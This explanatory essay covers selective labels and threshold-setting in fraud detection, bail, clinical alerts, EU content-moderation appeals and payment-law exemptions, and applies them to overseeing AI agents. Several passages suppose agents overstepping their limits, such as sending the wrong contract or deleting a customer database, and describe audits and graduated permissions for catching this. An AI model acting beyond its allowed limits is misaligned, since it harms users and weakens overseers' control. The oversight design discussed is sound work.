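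This is the *selective-labels* problem, in which people can see the outcome of a case (its "label") only if someone made a particular decision about it. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it for machine learning in 2017, using bail as their main example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that past bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk scores are supposed to predict. A court can see whether a released defendant fails to appear, but not whether a detained one would have. Doctors have a similar problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) calls verification bias. If only some patients get a definitive diagnosis, a test can look more or less accurate than it is.

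### How a bad threshold can look good

Suppose the shop's software blocks 1,000 payments a month, and 400 of them are legitimate. Only 20 of those 400 customers complain, so the shop's records show an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 40%.

In the earlier fraud example, each wrongful block cost the shop $40. The 20 known mistakes cost $800, and the other 380 cost $15,200 that nobody records. A manager who compares the recorded cost of blocking with the recorded cost of fraud will want the software to block more payments. Blocking more will create more mistakes, but most will also go unrecorded, so the records will still look good.

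The records also make poor training data. If the shop trains its next detector only on approved payments, the detector learns little about the kinds of payment the shop always blocks. If the shop instead counts every blocked payment as fraud, the new detector learns to repeat the old one's mistakes.

Statistical corrections can fix only part of this problem. One common correction gives extra weight to approved payments that resemble the blocked ones, but if the software blocks every payment from some country, there are no approved payments from that country to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026)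 adds that a judge may have relied on information that the algorithm never receives. The company usually has to collect some of the missing outcomes itself.

### Running silently before launch

A company can postpone the problem by running the system without letting it act. The software logs what it would have done while people carry on as before, and the company later compares the log with what happened. SCREEN, the Saudi sepsis trial, started every ward this way. Under its plan, the first wards kept their alerts masked for two months and the last wards for 18.

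Patients on a silent ward get no benefit from the alerts, so if the alerts work, a long silent period delays that benefit. A silent period also can't show how staff will respond to the alerts. Ordinary care still hides some outcomes. For example, if a doctor treats an infection before it turns into sepsis, the log may count a useful alert as a false one.

When an AI agent runs silently, it proposes each step while a person does the work, and its proposals can be compared with what the person did. This suits single decisions, such as whether to issue a refund. On a long task, the comparison is no longer reliable once the agent and the person disagree, because the agent's next step would have depended on the result of a step it never took.

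### Letting a random sample through

After launch, the shop can randomly choose some of the payments the software would block and treat them differently. For example, it might choose 50 such payments, 30 of them fraudulent. As in the earlier example, the employee costs $8 per payment and misses one fraud in ten.

| Treatment | Total cost | Outcomes the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Block them as usual | $800 | About 1, from a complaint |
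| Approve them all | $12,000 | All 50, once cardholders dispute the frauds |
| Send them to an employee | $1,600 | All 50, including 3 missed frauds that cardholders dispute |

Approving the sample costs $11,200 more than blocking it, while asking an employee costs only $800 more. With either method, the shop would estimate that about 40% of its blocks are wrong, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. Software should choose the sample, because employees might pick the payments that look most innocent.

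Random release is unacceptable when the harm would be severe or would fall on someone else. No platform should leave up a random sample of videos that endanger children. A reviewer can instead watch a removed video afterwards to tell whether it broke the rules. Similarly, an engineer can often check an AI agent's blocked command by running it in a sandbox. Fraud is harder to check because an honest payment and a fraudulent one may look identical until the cardholder sees the bill.

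### Auditing the cases that nobody questioned

A system that acts too readily makes hidden mistakes of another kind. If an agent sends a client the wrong version of a contract, its user may not find out for months. Someone should therefore check a random sample of the steps the agent took without asking.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 such steps a month and oversteps in 50 of them. Checking 300 at random, at two minutes each, takes ten hours and finds one or two of the 50 on average, with a 22% chance of finding none. The auditor can find more by checking risky steps more often. If 40 of the 50 are among the 1,000 steps that change shared files, checking 200 of those steps and 100 of the others will find about eight. The auditor should then calculate a rate for each group, since risky steps are heavily overrepresented in the combined sample.

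Comparing cases on either side of a threshold requires no extra checks. The Wikipedia and Facebook studies used this method to measure the effects of flags and deletions, but a company can also use it to check the threshold. Employees already review payments that score just below the blocking cut-off, and these should be about as risky as the payments just above it. If only 15% of the reviewed payments are fraudulent, the software is probably blocking payments with about a 15% chance of fraud, even though blocking is the cheapest response only above 40%. The comparison does not show how risky payments with much higher scores are. It can also mislead if criminals have learned the cut-off and keep their payments just under it.

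### Appeals as protection and as data

Telling people about a decision and letting them contest it protects them from mistakes and reveals some mistakes that are missing from the system's own records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to do both. According to the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*, platforms must give users specific reasons for removing content, and a public database collects those reasons. Users can appeal to the platform and also take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts.

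The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems since the Act took effect, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. It does not give separate figures for decisions by software and by people, so the 30% can't show how accurate automatic moderation is. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

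Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reports about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026 (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. In the other 7,378, the platform sent no content, so the user won by default. A default shows only that the platform didn't supply the content, so the 88% overturn rate that includes defaults doesn't measure how often platforms made mistakes.

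The centre also hears complaints about posts that a platform left up. It overturned 63% of those decisions, compared with 52% of decisions to remove a post. Platforms are evidently making both kinds of mistake, and removing posts at a lower score would leave fewer posts wrongly up but wrongly remove more.

As with YouTube's removals in 2020, the success rate among appeals probably overstates the error rate for all decisions, while the number of successful appeals understates the number of mistakes. Some people don't appeal because they never notice that a platform has hidden their post, can't find the form, or decide that one comment isn't worth the effort. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) advises platforms to simplify the process or risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue. A platform with few appeals may have made good decisions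 or made the appeal link hard to find.

Checking a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed gives a much better estimate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 30,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 9,000, so at least 0.9% of removals were mistakes. The platform then checks a random 400 of the other 970,000 and finds that 20, or 5%, were wrong. That suggests another 48,500 mistakes, for a total of 57,500. About 5.8% of removals would then be mistakes, and appeals would have uncovered fewer than one in six of them.

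Each reversal should go back to the people who maintain the system, along with the score and the rule behind the decision. The centre overturned 65% of removals for restricted goods but 43% of those for harassment. A platform with a gap like that should check how it applies the restricted-goods rule before it changes any threshold, because the rule itself may be at fault, as it was with MiDAS.

A reversal protects the user only if it undoes everything that followed from the decision. After TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, the centre found that the post hadn't broken the rule. TikTok followed its recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike against the account. But the centre takes 65 days on average to decide a case, its decisions aren't binding, and platforms don't consistently report whether they have followed them.

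### A hospital that retired its alerts

In 2020, the records system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had 419 alerts, which appeared a total of 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted them 1.5% of the time, and accepted 9.1% of the 42,982 weekly alerts that interrupted someone's work. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a programme in which doctors, nurses and other staff volunteered to review alerts and competed for prizes.

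The organizers ranked groups of alerts by how much trouble they caused, giving each override of an interrupting alert ten times the weight of an ordinary appearance. Volunteers reviewed cases where staff had overridden an alert, read the staff's comments, and checked the medical evidence. They discussed any change with the affected departments, tested it, and monitored the results after release.

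| | March–May 2020 | June–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 8 | 20 |
| Alerts reviewed | 29 | 55 |
| Left unchanged | 12 | 20 |
| Modified | 13 | 29 |
| Turned off | 4 | 6 |
| Reduction in weekly alerts | 49,026 | 22,201 |

The total reduction was about 71,000 alerts a week, or 15%. These figures allow for a decline in the alerts that nobody changed, perhaps due to the pandemic or the season. More than half of the reduction (40,813 a week) came from turning off one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness. One volunteer kept a reminder about high blood pressure in children but replaced the interrupting alert with a mark beside the reading in the patient's chart.

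McCoy and colleagues don't report what happened to patients, so the programme shows that a hospital can cut its alerts quickly, but not that it can do so safely. Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns* reports that Indiana University Health first removed about 10 alert rules, watched for negative effects for a month, saw none, and then removed as many as 30 at a time. A month is long enough to notice a common problem, but not to rule out a rare one. If an alert had been preventing one serious injury a year, there is a 92% chance that no such injury would have occurred in the first month without it.

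A low acceptance rate is not enough reason to retire an alert about something dangerous. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital said that for more serious things, "having false positives is tolerable." A hospital that is unsure whether to retire an alert could hide it from clinicians but keep it running, then check whether the patients who trigger it come to harm.

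### A legal link between fraud rates and freedom

EU payment law normally requires customers who pay online to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a bank or other payment provider skip this check for low-risk payments, up to an amount that depends on the provider's measured fraud rate.

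| Largest payment that can skip the check | Maximum fraud rate, card payments | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of that type over 90 days. It includes payments that went through the check, and it counts fraud even if the provider recovers the money. Even with a low rate, the provider must score each payment as it happens, and can't skip the check if it sees signs of trouble such as unusual spending or malware.

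Suppose a bank handles €200 million of online card payments in 90 days, of which €100,000 are fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can skip the check for payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €130,000, the rate becomes 0.065%, and the bank must immediately tell its regulator how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above 0.06% for a second consecutive quarter, the bank must lower its limit to €100. It can return to €250 after one quarter at or below 0.06%, once it has given the regulator evidence of the lower rate.

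Auditors independent of the bank's operations check the method and the reported fraud rates every year. An outside firm must do this in the first year and at least every three years after that. A payment usually involves two providers, one for the shop and one for the customer. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that only the provider using the exemption has to keep its fraud rate within the limit.

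The rule works because fraud victims usually complain. But it doesn't count honest customers whose payments a bank refuses, so a bank could earn a higher limit by refusing more payments.

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace the law behind this system, but it hasn't changed the table yet. EU governments approved the text on 29 October 2026, and a few days later the European Parliament still had to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, in September 2028 at the earliest. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, write that the agreed text keeps the identity check and clarifies when the exemptions apply. The numbers could still change, because new technical standards, including criteria for exemptions, are due 12 months after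 the law enters into force (Sartor and Orban, 2026, *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*).

### What an equivalent for AI agents would need

A company could let its agent issue larger refunds alone as the agent's record improves. Under the cost formula, if asking an employee costs $5 and a wrong refund loses the whole amount, the agent should act alone only if its error rate is below $5 divided by the size of the refund. An auditor who checks a number of refunds and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 divided by that number.

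| Size of refund | Highest acceptable error rate | Checks needed, with no mistakes found |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 25% | 12 |
| $100 | 5% | 60 |
| $500 | 1% | 300 |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |

A shop that issues twenty $5,000 refunds a year would need 150 years to collect enough evidence for the last row. A good record can therefore justify giving an agent more freedom with common, minor actions, but seldom with rare and serious ones, which people should still decide. Success with small refunds is also weak evidence about large ones, which may involve different contracts and attract more determined fraudsters.

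The company would also need to define a mistake. It can't rely on complaints as banks do, because a user may never notice that an agent overstepped. It would have to measure the error rate through random audits against written limits, and it should count unnecessary questions as mistakes too.

Each kind of action needs its own record, much as the EU table separates cards from transfers. After a new model or a major change to its tools, the agent should return to a lower limit until auditors have checked enough of its new work. The company should also withdraw permissions faster than the EU rule does. Although a bank can absorb two bad quarters of small frauds, an agent that has deleted one customer database should lose permission to delete databases the same day.

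### When to move a threshold

| Sign | Change to consider |
|---|---|
| Reviewers who reliably catch planted mistakes approve nearly all the questions closest to the threshold | Let the agent act at a lower confidence |
| Audits find too many mistakes in steps just above the threshold for acting | Require higher confidence, or recalibrate the estimate |
| Well over 40% of payments just below the shop's blocking cut-off are fraudulent | Lower the cut-off, so that the software blocks more |
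| Well under 40% of sampled payments just above the cut-off are fraudulent | Raise the cut-off, so that it blocks fewer |
| More requests expire unanswered | Escalate a narrower range of cases, or add reviewers |
| Mistakes become easier to undo, for example because of new backups | Let the agent act at a lower confidence |

With a cost ratio of 20, "too many mistakes" in the second row means more than 5%. The first row depends on the planted mistakes because a high approval rate alone could mean either that the agent asks too often or that reviewers aren't reading the requests. If expired requests concern an agent's own risky steps, the company can give the agent fewer such tasks until reviewers catch up, but it shouldn't let the agent take those steps without approval.

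A rise in fraud is not in itself a reason to move the threshold. If the detector's probabilities are still accurate, 40% remains the right point for blocking because the costs haven't changed. The software will block more payments at the same threshold. But a cut-off on a score that isn't a probability, such as the hospitals' sepsis scores, may need to move.

Results from small samples also vary by chance. If 40% of all blocked payments are honest, a random monthly sample of 50 will contain between 13 and 27 honest ones in about 19 months out of 20, so a single month with 26 is no reason to change anything. Fraud in the latest month will nearly always look low because cardholders may take weeks to dispute a charge, and a manager who loosens the threshold too soon in response will let more fraud through.
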